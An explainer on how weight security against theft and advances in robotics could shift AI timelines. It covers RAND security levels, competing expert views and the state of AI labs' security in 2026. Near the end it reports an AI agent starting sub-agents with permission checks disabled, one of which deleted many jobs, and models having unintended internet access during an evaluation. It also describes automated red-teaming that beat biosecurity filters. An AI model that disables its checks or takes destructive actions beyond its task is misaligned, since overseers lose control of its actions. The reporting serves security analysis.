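# Weight security and robotics as near-term accelerants of AI progress, and their effect on timelines

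## How an advance can change the date of advanced AI

Weight security is the protection of trained artificial intelligence (AI) models against theft. Robotics is the engineering of machines that sense the physical world and act on it. Companies and governments could deliberately advance both fields within a few years, but forecasters disagree about whether this would bring very capable AI sooner, later, or at the same time but under different people's control. An *accelerant* is an advance in either field that is achievable within about three years and could change the pace of AI progress in either direction. Strong security may slow the developers who adopt it, and better robots may not speed up AI research at all.

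### Timelines and milestones

A *timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone, usually given as a range of dates with probabilities. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the forecaster Eli Lifland gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate coding by the middle of 2027, a 50% chance by the middle of 2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. This forecast is lopsided, with half the probability falling within about seven years and much of the rest spread over the following decades. Lifland has since revised the dates.

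A forecast should name its milestone because the date depends heavily on it. Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2026 in Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter she edits, that people who expect powerful AI within a few years can easily double or triple their median forecast by changing the definition. Forecasting sites show the same effect. In an October 2025 snapshot, the forecast for *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020) was October 2033, while the forecast for a related question about "weakly general" AI was August 2027.

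Forecasts of advanced AI often refer to four milestones, including the *automated coder* and the *automated AI researcher*. The AI Futures Project (2026) defines an automated coder, roughly, as an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. An automated AI researcher can also do the rest of the job, which includes choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. Forecasters call these skills research taste. The gap between the two milestones may be large. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) pointed out that coding takes up less of AI researchers' time as machines take it over, and that automation of longer, messier tasks could lag by many years.

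The next milestone is AI that can do all remote work, meaning any job that a person can do at a computer. The Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, reports that some researchers expect "drop-in remote workers". Definitions vary here too. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts fifteen forecasts of when AI will do *most* purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people. It acknowledges that some of the forecasts fit this definition only loosely.

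The last kind of advanced AI can also do physical work. Cotra proposed a demanding version in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, a self-sufficient AI population with enough chips, power plants and robots to keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. Cotra thought this was possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. This definition includes robots, which an AI coder or researcher working entirely in software doesn't need.

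Forecasts of a single milestone also depend on the method used. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), METR, which measures what AI systems can do, examined the AI Futures Project's model. Changing one uncertain parameter in that model could shift the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The parameter governs whether the length of tasks AI can complete grows faster than exponentially. The AI Futures Project has since added two other ways of estimating the date, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one based on company revenue, and found that all three gave similar answers.

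### Weights, secrets and distillation

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called *model weights*, which training adjusts until the model performs well. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, makes the case for guarding them. The weights condense everything that went into the model, including training runs that reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals them avoids that work and expense, and needs only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (the layout into which the numbers fit), which the weights may reveal. The files' size helps defenders, because terabytes of data are hard to copy out unnoticed.

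*Algorithmic secrets* are unpublished knowledge of how to train and run models well. They matter because methods improve quickly. The computing power that a language model needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). The large size of model weights helps protect them from theft, but secrets are small enough for an employee to memorize and take away. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, compares about 2 terabytes of weights with about 1 kilobyte for a useful share of a month's secrets. Dean called this a gap of around a million times, though the two figures differ by a factor of about two billion.

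The two kinds of theft also benefit a thief differently. Stolen weights let the thief use one model immediately and offer some hints about how it was built. Stolen secrets let the thief build successive generations of models, but only if it already has the chips, data and engineers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that had learned the technique before publication would not have gained a working model, but it could have improved every model it trained afterwards.

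*Distillation* is a third way to acquire a competitor's ability. A developer sends a strong model many questions and trains another model on its answers. The new model gains part of the original's ability without anyone accessing the original's weights. RAND lists distillation among the ways of attacking a model, but unlike stealing the weights, and awkwardly for the company, it uses the outputs that the company sells.

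### RAND's security levels

RAND defined five *security levels*, SL1 to SL5, to describe how well a company protects its weights. Each level corresponds to a class of attacker, which RAND calls an operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) and describes by the team, time and money the attacker has.

| Level | Attacker that the level should stop | Team | Time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
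| SL1 | Amateurs, untargeted attacks | One person with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making an opportunistic attempt | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | About 100 people in varied professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
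| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | About 1,000 people, years ahead of public methods | Years | Up to $1 billion |

The budgets exclude what the attacker already has, which for a state agency at the fourth level includes vast infrastructure, legal cover and the power to intercept communications. The most capable countries can each run more than 100 such operations a year. RAND defines SL5, the top security level, more cautiously than the others. A system at SL4 can "likely" stop most attacks of its class, while SL5 requires only a plausible claim that the system can do the same for its own class.

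A company can protect its weights at one security level and its secrets at another. Dean therefore split the scale in two, as did Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who give the example of a developer that protects weights at the fourth level and secrets at the second. They expect the lower two levels to disrupt daily work little. Protecting secrets at the third level begins to constrain researchers noticeably, and the top two levels would reshape how a company operates, with isolated buildings, vetted staff and limits on travel.

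### How a robot learns from demonstrations

A *robot policy* is the trained model that turns what a robot senses into movements. One way to train it is from demonstrations, in which a person controls the robot remotely (*teleoperation*) to perform a task such as folding a towel. A computer records the camera and joint sensor readings at each moment, along with the person's commands. The full recording of a task, with its observations, actions and outcome, is an *episode*. Training adjusts the policy's weights until it responds to the recorded observations with something close to the person's commands. When the robot runs on its own, it repeatedly reads its sensors, computes the next movement and makes it. Episodes are slow to collect, and those from one *embodiment*, a body with its own joints and hands, may transfer poorly to another. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) contrasts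 the trillions of text fragments used to train a language model with the roughly one million episodes in the largest robot datasets. The units are not comparable, since one episode holds many sensor readings, but a person has to perform every demonstration, whereas the text was already on the internet.

### Three ways an advance can matter

An advance can change the date when the milestone is first reached by speeding up or slowing down the leading developers. Security slows them down if it takes up researchers' time. Robots speed them up if they build data centres, chip factories or power plants faster than people would, and so give the developers more computing power before the milestone is reached.

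An advance can instead change the pace of the developers who are behind. Stolen weights help a rival who lacks them, and good security prevents this. In these cases, the date when advanced AI first arrives may not change. The *lead* is the time by which one developer or country is ahead of another in capability. The AI Futures Project cites an estimate of about seven months for the leading US companies over the leading Chinese one. If a theft saves the follower five months, the leader still gets there first, on the same date, but its lead shrinks to two months. The date changes only if the follower overtakes the leader or the leader reacts. Dean describes such a reaction in a scenario where a Chinese theft of weights in early 2027 prompts the leading US company to adopt much stricter security.

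Finally, an advance can satisfy part of the milestone's definition. If the milestone includes physical work, AI reaches it only when both the thinking and the robots are good enough, so the later of the two sets the date. If the cognitive part will be ready in month 48 and the robots in month 60, getting the robots ready six months earlier brings the milestone forward by six months. If the robots would have been ready in month 40 anyway, the same improvement doesn't change the date. For an automated coder, robots affect the date only by changing the leaders' pace.

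### The arithmetic of dates

A change of pace converts into a change of date by simple arithmetic. (The numbers in the examples are illustrations, not estimates.) Measure the remaining work in months at the pace developers would keep without the advance. If the advance multiplies that pace by *m* for *d* months before the milestone, developers complete *m* × *d* months' worth of work in that time where they would have completed *d*. The surplus comes off the end:

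months saved = (*m* − 1) × *d*

A security programme that slows the leaders by 10% for 12 months has *m* = 0.9, so the saving is −0.1 × 12 = −1.2 months, which means the milestone arrives 1.2 months late. Everyone in the company would notice a slowdown of this size, but the delay stays this small if the slowdown ends after a year.

The time an accelerant saves depends as much on when it takes effect as on how much it raises the pace. Suppose 48 months of work remain and an accelerant raises the pace by 20%. If it works from the first day, developers finish in 48 ÷ 1.2 = 40 months and save eight. If it takes effect only in month 36, the remaining 12 months of work take ten, so developers finish in month 46 and save two. The formula gives the same result, since the higher pace lasts ten months and 0.2 × 10 = 2. Even a much stronger accelerant that starts in month 36 cannot save more than the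 12 months left. A robot programme or a secure data centre that takes three years to build therefore changes a four-year forecast very little.

The multiplier has to describe the speed of overall progress. If one activity makes up a tenth of the work and an advance doubles its speed, total time falls by a twentieth, so the overall pace rises by only about 5%. AI Futures Project includes a similar limit in its model, where further speedups in coding help less and less because researchers still wait for computing power to run their experiments.

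The formula is exact when the pace of progress depends only on how much has already been done, even if earlier progress speeds up later progress. It overestimates the time saved when the pace rises over time regardless of progress, for instance because new data centres open on a fixed schedule. If developers will be working twice as fast by the end, an extra month's worth of progress at today's pace will save them only half a month.

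Forecasters use pace multipliers. In 2026, the AI Futures Project compared events with the *AI 2027* scenario and judged that they were unfolding at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's speed. The automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of that speed, or in early 2028 at 60%.

A timeline is a spread of possible dates, and an accelerant shifts only the dates that fall after it takes effect, with later dates shifting more. If the same 20% gain begins in month 36, it makes no difference if AI would already have reached the milestone in month 24. If AI would otherwise have reached the milestone in month 120, the gain cuts the remaining 84 months of work to 70, and the milestone arrives 14 months sooner.

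A forecast may already include some of the shift. The AI Futures Project's model omits automated hardware production, but Lifland allowed for it by hand in the project's 2025 forecast. Partly for that reason, Lifland raised the chance of getting from an automated coder to superintelligence within three years from 43% to 60%, so adding a robot speed-up to the 60% figure would count some of it twice. A slowdown caused by government security rules would have to be added separately, because the project now states its dates on the condition that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible.

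## The main views on security, robots and the pace of AI

The debates about weight security and robots mostly involve different people. On security, some want AI companies to protect their models against foreign states as soon as possible, while others think this would achieve little or slow the companies down too much. On robots, some expect machines that can do most physical work soon after AI can do most mental work, while others expect hardware and institutions to hold progress back. Most of these writers are discussing national security, misuse or economic growth, and few forecast a milestone, so the implications of their views for timelines have to be inferred.

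### Lock down the labs now

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known case for security in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He focused on the moment when AI can do the work of an AI researcher. A company with such a model could use many copies of it to build better models, which could then do still better research. Forecasters call this feedback loop an *intelligence explosion*. A rival that stole the model at that moment could start the same loop, even if its own research had been far behind, and the leader would lose its advantage. Aschenbrenner accepted that stealing an earlier model such as GPT-4 would not help a rival much.

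Aschenbrenner argued that the size of the lead matters as well as who finishes first. A lead of one or two years gives a developer time to stop and check that its systems are safe, but a lead of a month or two doesn't. A theft of model weights that left the United States narrowly in front would therefore still do great harm. He also thought China might build data centres and power plants faster and with less caution, in which case equally good models could be enough for it to win.

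Security work is urgent because it takes so long. Protecting weights from a state requires isolated data centres, vetted staff and new kinds of hardware encryption, which Aschenbrenner expected to take years and to need government help. He cited RAND's report on model weights, led by Sella Nevo, for the technical details. If the work starts only when a model is worth stealing, the company must either carry on and probably have the model stolen, or stop until the security is ready, which may lose it the lead. Algorithmic secrets need protection even earlier, because researchers discover the key methods years before anyone trains the decisive model. Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that important secrets would leak to China within 12 to 24 months unless companies changed course.

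Aschenbrenner answered the objection that security slows research by arguing, first, that companies face a collective problem. A company that alone accepts a 10% slowdown falls behind its competitors, but if every US company accepts it, the country keeps 90% of its pace and stops giving its results away. By the arithmetic of the previous section, a 10% slowdown lasting two years delays a milestone by 2.4 months, well within the estimated US lead of about seven months. He also argued that a government will eventually impose strict security anyway, and that companies will lose less time if they tighten their rules gradually than if they have to do it all at once.

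Events since 2024 don't settle whether Aschenbrenner was right. He expected US companies to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, and their seven-month lead is much shorter than that. The secrets may have leaked, as he feared. But Chinese companies may also have rediscovered the methods, read about them or distilled US models, in which case better security would have preserved less of the lead.

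The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold reached a similar conclusion in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025), which proposed sorting models by risk. Low-risk models would stay unregulated, while the government would treat the most dangerous ones, and the methods for building them, as state secrets. Arnold proposed this even though he has written at length about the harm that excessive government secrecy does. His argument is again about timing, since secure facilities take years to build and models improve within months. Some preparation has begun. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes more than 50 participants, from AI companies, chip suppliers and elsewhere, who are drawing up a standard for RAND's top security level.

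Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also wants state-proof security but doubts that it will come in time. Greenblatt would like weights to have SL5 protection once AI makes research labour about ten times as productive. Soon afterwards, companies would need equal protection for their secrets, and against spies who secretly run the model on the company's own computers. In *DeepSeek’s success isn’t much of an update on a smaller US-China gap*, Greenblatt set out what is likely to happen instead if advanced AI comes soon:

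- When AI first multiplies research labour tenfold, security is weak, and any state that wants the model can take it.
- When AI outperforms top human experts, security is better, but states are also more interested, and one of them probably steals the model.
- When AI is far beyond human ability, security is good enough to stop the theft, partly because AI systems have helped to build it.

Greenblatt also expects the United States to steal a Chinese company's models if that company takes the lead and keeps them private. In this view, the leading countries have similar models in the most important years, and security mainly determines who has the models that come after.

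Stronger security might also speed up the race it is meant to calm. A short forum post, *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, suggests that if the loser can steal the winner's model, winning is worth less and losing is less frightening. Secure weights make the outcome matter more, so each country has more reason to hurry. The post presents this as a possibility and does not estimate the size of the effect. The effect would work against Aschenbrenner's hope that a secure leader would use its lead to slow down. Which of the two is larger probably depends on whether the leader knows how far ahead it is.

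### Weight security changes little or costs too much

AI abilities can spread without theft. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, make this argument in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but AI has no equivalent because the main techniques are public and a capable state can match the best models within months. Developers also release *open-weight models*, which anyone can download and run and which are only months behind the best private ones.

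A government that seriously tried to stop the spread would therefore have to restrict open-weight models, then paid access to private ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers between countries. Kapoor and Narayanan expect such demands to keep growing as the technology improves. They would rather build *resilience*, society's capacity to withstand attacks and recover from them. Their example is software that finds security flaws automatically. It has been free and far better than unaided people for years, and it became a standard tool for defenders. *You Can't Export Control the Future*, from the think tank International Center for Law and Economics, likewise puts hardening deployed systems ahead of denying technology to adversaries.

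Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, agrees with much of this but limits where it applies. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she distinguishes between trying to control the most advanced models of the day, which always need enormous computing clusters, and trying to control a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Controlling a fixed ability gets harder every year, because the cost of reproducing it falls quickly once someone has achieved it. Toner compares this to a world where a bomb needs less and less uranium, until anyone with a large plot of land has enough in the soil. She recommends using the months or years before an ability spreads to prepare for it. Her argument does not cover the most advanced models or the danger of AI systems taking over.

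The spread of AI abilities is a good reason not to rely on keeping a dangerous capability from everyone forever. It is a weaker reason to leave the newest model unprotected, since Aschenbrenner's argument requires the model to stay secret only for the year or two when the lead matters. Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that states can catch up within months bears directly on that lead, because if they are right, even perfect security would preserve it only for months.

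A shortage of chips may limit a country that steals a model more than security does, since with few chips it can run fewer copies of the model and so do less research with them. Greenblatt thinks computing power will be the most important difference between countries once the early models have been stolen, and concludes that chip export controls are especially important. These would have to cover the chips that run models as well as those that train them. Greenblatt also concedes that the rise of competitive Chinese companies makes security somewhat less appealing and much harder to sell politically. A rival that can almost build a model itself gains less by stealing it. But it would also put the stolen model to use sooner, which is why Greenblatt still considers even marginal improvements in security important.

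Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the safety policy at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explained the change in a personal post in February 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Many readers had understood the old policy to require protection against state attackers once models reached certain abilities, which Anthropic's leadership thought might arrive within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in that time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the company's models so severely that the effect would be similar. One difficulty is that a company with many customers keeps copies of its weights in many internet-connected data centres.

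Karnofsky opposed slowing down in this way while other companies carried on. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic's own justification was the risk of less responsible developers taking the lead. Karnofsky still called weight security extremely important, but was no longer sure it deserved priority over more ordinary security work.

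Karnofsky and Aschenbrenner agree that a company acting alone bears the burden of security while its competitors benefit, but they disagree about the remedy. Aschenbrenner wanted all US companies to accept the same burden, with the government's help, while Karnofsky doesn't think other developers would go along. They also have very different delays in mind. A 10% slowdown for two years would use up about a third of a seven-month lead, while a one-year pause would leave the leader five months behind. AI Lab Watch, a site that follows companies' safety practices, expects companies to abandon strong security plans because of the cost, and notes that their safety policies allow this.

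### Capable AI brings capable robots

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes how physical production could grow the way software might. Robots would build factories, the factories would build more and better robots, and each round would be larger than the last. Davidson and Hadshar call this an *industrial explosion* and expect it to begin after the intelligence explosion, because mental work leaves more records to learn from and avoids real-world frictions, which makes it easier to automate. Physical growth would also be slower, since a company can copy a finished model millions of times almost at once but would need years to build millions of robots.

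The first stage in Davidson and Hadshar's account needs no new robots. AI systems would direct human workers, using cameras to watch them and advise each one in real time, and would plan the work of whole factories. Output would rise until it reached the limits of human labour. Robots would then take over more of the tasks, and eventually very small machines would build things even faster. Davidson and Hadshar present this as a rough research note and say they are not confident in its conclusions.

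*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives a fuller argument for why robots would follow artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, notes that remote jobs include mechanical engineering and animation, which require spatial reasoning and predicting how objects behave. Binder infers that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a machine.

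On this view, the machines themselves are already good enough. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but engineers had to program every movement in advance. Machines controlled remotely by people have handled radioactive material, built structures under water and performed surgery. The machines lacked a cheap and competent controller, which AI would supply.

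Robots would speed up growth because labor limits it today. A factory owner can buy more machines but can't manufacture more workers. Once robots do the work, most output can go into further expansion, and Binder calculates that the economy could double roughly every year even with existing technology. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before labor ran short again. Slow adoption would delay the process by a few years. Regulation could stop it only if every country refused to allow the robots, and Binder expects at least one to allow them because doing so would make it much richer.

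The weakest step in Binder's argument is the one from remote work to physical control. An engineer can design a connector without feeling it click into place, so skill at designing one doesn't guarantee skill at fitting it. Remote operation supports Binder by showing that existing machines can do skilled work under human control. But operators have mostly used such machines where a person couldn't go, so this doesn't show that the machines can work fast enough, or for long enough without repair, to compete with ordinary workers.

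On this view, AI comes first and robots follow, so robots would mainly affect timelines for milestones that include physical work. Davidson and Hadshar also expect robots to speed up later AI progress by expanding the supply of chips and energy.

### Hardware and institutions set the pace

John VerWey of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, is more cautious about the same developments. In *Physical AI*, VerWey (2026) accepts that a cycle could form in which better AI attracts investment, investment improves the hardware, and better hardware collects data for training the AI. But motors, batteries and sensors improve much more slowly than software, and suppliers have no standard parts to make in large numbers. Robots still do best at the single task their makers designed them for. VerWey would be pleasantly surprised to see an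 affordable humanoid robot that outperforms people within ten years.

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, is more sceptical still. His September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, argued that the billions going into training humanoid robots won't give them skilful hands. His main reason is touch. OODA Loop's *Famed roboticist says humanoid robot bubble is doomed to burst* summarises the argument: companies such as Tesla hope to teach robots with videos of people at work, but a human hand contains thousands of touch sensors, which no robot comes close to matching. Video doesn't record what those sensors detect. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that Brooks calls the idea of humanoids as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking".

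Brooks also expects robot prices to fall much less than computer prices did. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes his reasoning that digital technology could improve exponentially but a machine that lifts real loads can't. Today's robots may be about four times as large as they need to be, so the price might fall by a factor of four. Binder's argument doesn't depend on robots getting cheaper as fast as computer chips, because a robot that costs about as much as a car would already pay for itself.

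Brooks and Binder agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Brooks predicts plenty of machines called humanoids in fifteen years, but expects them to look like neither people nor today's humanoids, and Binder also thinks useful robots needn't resemble people. They differ on whether robots need a good sense of touch. Binder points to amputees who farm and weld with a split hook, a pair of simple metal fingers with no feeling. This is fair evidence that much useful work needs less dexterity than Brooks has in mind, though it is poor evidence about finer jobs, such as VerWey's example of sorting a bucket of mismatched screws.

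Institutions might be slow even where the hardware works. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research organisation built around this idea, which Narayanan and Kapoor had introduced in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Kapoor and colleagues call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than the technology will. In medicine, for instance, AI may find drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years, so they ask whether trials could be made quicker without becoming less safe. They place themselves between people who think superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) will overcome such obstacles and people who want to keep existing institutions as they are.

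Kapoor and colleagues' argument concerns AI research as well as the wider economy. They see a growing gap between tasks with answers that a computer can check, where AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended tasks, where it has improved less. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers by AI agents. If the gap lasts, an automated coder could arrive well before an automated AI researcher. However, these results apply to the agents of 2026, and the team plans to repeat the tests as models improve.

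### How the views combine

Nothing about robots follows from a position on security, or the other way round. The table gives the consequences of each combination.

| | Robots soon follow capable AI | Hardware and institutions hold robots back |
|---|---|---|
| Theft erases the leader's advantage | The leader loses an industrial head start along with its research lead | Theft matters mainly for AI research, hacking and other work done in software |
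| Rivals keep up without theft | Countries reach capable AI at similar times, then compete over factories, energy and chips | Models spread widely but change society slowly, which leaves time to adapt |

Kapoor and Narayanan hold the bottom-right combination of views. Binder says little about security but gives a reason to worry about theft, since a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. Someone who accepts both Binder's growth rates and Aschenbrenner's fears has more reason to worry about a stolen model than someone who accepts only the fears. Theft can still do harm when institutions adopt AI slowly. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves note that an attacker can use a technology to do damage before organisations adopt it.

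### The questions that divide them

Aschenbrenner, Arnold and Karnofsky all think companies would need years to build security that can keep out state attackers. Aschenbrenner and Arnold conclude that companies should start immediately, while Karnofsky concludes that they shouldn't promise to finish by the time AI reaches a given level of ability. It is still unclear how much faster a determined programme could be with government help and perhaps with AI doing some of the work.

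Predictions of how weight security would affect the companies that adopt it range from a mild slowdown to a pause of several years. Much depends on whether a company can keep selling access to its models while protecting them, and on whether its competitors have to follow the same rules.

A stolen model is worth most to a rival that has plenty of chips but lags in research. It is worth less to one that could soon build something similar or get much of the same ability by distilling a public model. The gain from theft also changes over time, because a model that can do AI research is worth far more to a thief than one that can only assist with it.

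*How fast can robots improve, and how fast can factories build them?* Binder's argument requires robots good enough for construction and factory work, which is a lower standard than the human-like dexterity that Brooks considers out of reach for today's humanoids. More training data might solve the problem of controlling robots, but not the problem of supplying enough motors and sensors. Even a robot that works well in a laboratory may take years to manufacture by the million.

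Davidson and Hadshar expect AI research to accelerate before robotics does. A shortage of chips or electricity could still slow that research, and faster construction, by people or robots, would then help.

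## How quickly could model weights be secured against states?

At the end of 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could count on stopping a capable state from stealing its models. The Financial Times reported on 4 December that security reviews put both companies at or just below SL3, the RAND level for resisting cybercrime syndicates and industrial spies. The newspaper's sources for the ratings were two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify its report (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, who used to work on the National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

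Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a fair objection to the exact rating. An outsider can miss controls that a company keeps quiet about, or fail to notice that controls have failed, so the true level could be higher or lower. But Anthropic concedes the more important finding, so the objection hardly affects it. In its August 2026 risk report, the company wrote that its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders, or state attackers using chains of new *zero-days* (flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about). It added that no leading AI developer could stop such attackers, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for security specialists. OpenAI's rating rests on the newspaper's sources and Rosen's judgement.

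Anthropic measures itself against its own standard, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which differs from RAND's similarly named SL3. ASL-3 security is meant to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. RAND's SL3 also covers insiders. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders from ASL-3, according to its policy log (Anthropic, 2026). Until then, it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". A company could therefore meet ASL-3 and still fall just short of SL3, which would fit the reviewers' rating.

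### Protections that take months

The quickest protections to put in place are changes to software and working rules. In 2024, RAND recommended that companies keep fewer copies of their weights, give fewer people access to them and harden the software staff use to work with them. RAND judged that a company could carry out most of the urgent recommendations in about a year if it prioritized them.

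Anthropic's record roughly fits this estimate. In October 2024, Anthropic listed the controls it planned for ASL-3. Staff would get only temporary access to weights, after a colleague approved the request and they confirmed it with a hardware security key. Their computers would run only approved software, and fake weight files would serve as traps for intruders. Anthropic published a report on implementing the standard seven months later, in May 2025. This slightly overstates how fast the company moved, because many of the controls were already in place in October and it narrowed the standard in the same month as the report.

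A simple limit on how fast data can leave a network can hamper even a skilled thief. Suppose a model's weights fill 2 terabytes, as Dean assumed in the *AI 2027* security forecast. A thief could copy them in about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second, but would need more than 18 days at ten megabits per second, which gives defenders time to notice.

But the company can't set the limit on outgoing data below what its customers need. A data centre that sends out a million fragments of text per second, at about four bytes each, uses 32 megabits per second. A thief who took over that whole stream could carry the weights out in under six days. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026) describes a prototype that checks whether outgoing text really came from a particular model. Such a check could stop a thief from disguising pieces of the weights as answers. It would do little to protect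 algorithmic secrets, which an employee can memorize.

Controls also have to apply everywhere, and companies sometimes learn by accident that they don't. ai.rud.is reports that an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The company wasn't logging this employee's use of AI. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs, which alerted the company. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, also reports that models in an Anthropic evaluation had unintended internet access 141,006 times. The company found this only when events at OpenAI prompted a large review of past runs. Nobody stole weights in either case, but a spy could exploit similar gaps.

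Anthropic's main security goal, to complete a strong majority of a list of improvements by 1 July 2027, is meant to close such gaps. In October 2026, the company added the physical security of data centres to this work because it is now building its own. The deadline may come too late for the most important models. Anthropic thinks AI could plausibly fully automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, about when Aschenbrenner and Greenblatt would most want the weights protected. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, including a system in which AI searches comprehensive records of its development work for signs of spying or sabotage. The improvements due by July are not among the goals it lists for that point.

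The White House has set a nearer deadline of 31 January 2027 for minimum standards on AI companies' internal controls. That leaves time to write rules on access and record-keeping, and perhaps to adopt some of them, but not to build anything.

### Protections that take years

A state can attack in ways that software doesn't stop. Its agents can recruit or threaten an employee, tamper with equipment before delivery, or pick up the faint signals that computers give off from outside the building. The SL5 Task Force published a draft standard for RAND's top security level in March 2026. The measures that take longest to put in place are shielded facilities, AI chips with built-in protection, vetted staff and trusted supply chains.

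Shielding is easiest to add while a data centre is under construction, because it affects the walls, power supply and cooling. Adding it later means taking expensive chips out of service. Companies have reason to decide early, because they are building many data centres now and may later have to alter any without shielding or stop using them for their best models. Rapid expansion also creates new places to attack. Anthropic expects its weights to become harder to protect partly because new computing capacity comes from several providers, some with less mature security than others.

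A chip with built-in protection would keep the weights encrypted until they were inside it and would release only the model's answers, so someone who controlled the rest of the computer couldn't copy the weights. Chipmakers have to design such a chip, test it for hidden flaws and manufacture it in quantity. AI companies then have to replace the chips they already own, or keep their most valuable models off them. Trusted supply chains also take time, because a company that finds it can't trust the maker of a part may have no other supplier, and a new one could need years to build a factory.

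AI labs have started to guard against insider threats. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and separates parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence for roles that monitor its own employees. In a filing before its stock market listing, it wrote that people seeking jobs under false identities had targeted it and that it expected more of them. A company can hire investigators within months, but they then have to examine each employee's past, finances and foreign contacts, and much of that requires government records. They have to vet existing employees as well as new recruits, because existing employees know the most.

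Isolation from outside networks is the requirement with the best public evidence on timing. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Rosen named it as a necessary step, along with tighter control of suppliers and employee access. Anthropic had planned to finish the first phase of a project on isolated networks by mid-May 2026. It postponed this to the end of September so that the same people could work on broad hardening, and wrote that early discussions had left it "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within one to two years.

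By October, Anthropic had built prototypes of its main research workflows under extreme security and begun regularly using some of the necessary controls. Most of the effort went into measuring how much the restrictions would reduce productivity. The company largely left out the matching physical protections to prioritise other work. It plans to run some finished models in isolated environments soon, which should be easier than isolating research because a finished model needs only a narrow channel for questions and answers, while researchers constantly bring in new code and data.

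The progress in October suggests that the scepticism in May was a little too strong, at least for finished models. But a prototype without physical security is still a long way from a working company that a state can't break into. A shortage of skilled people also limits the speed of progress, because those who could build the isolated network were also fixing ordinary weaknesses. More money might ease this shortage. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies' spending on cybersecurity doesn't match what they say about the risk, and that the government should require them to do more.

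### How far AI could shorten the work

AI could supply much of the skilled labour that software protection needs. The clearest measurement comes from Anthropic's *red-teaming*, in which a company attacks its own systems to find weaknesses before others do. Anthropic's automated system tried to get past the filters that block help with biological weapons, using eight questions against each of three generations of filter. It beat the best human entries from a prize scheme in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the human competitions had run for weeks or months.

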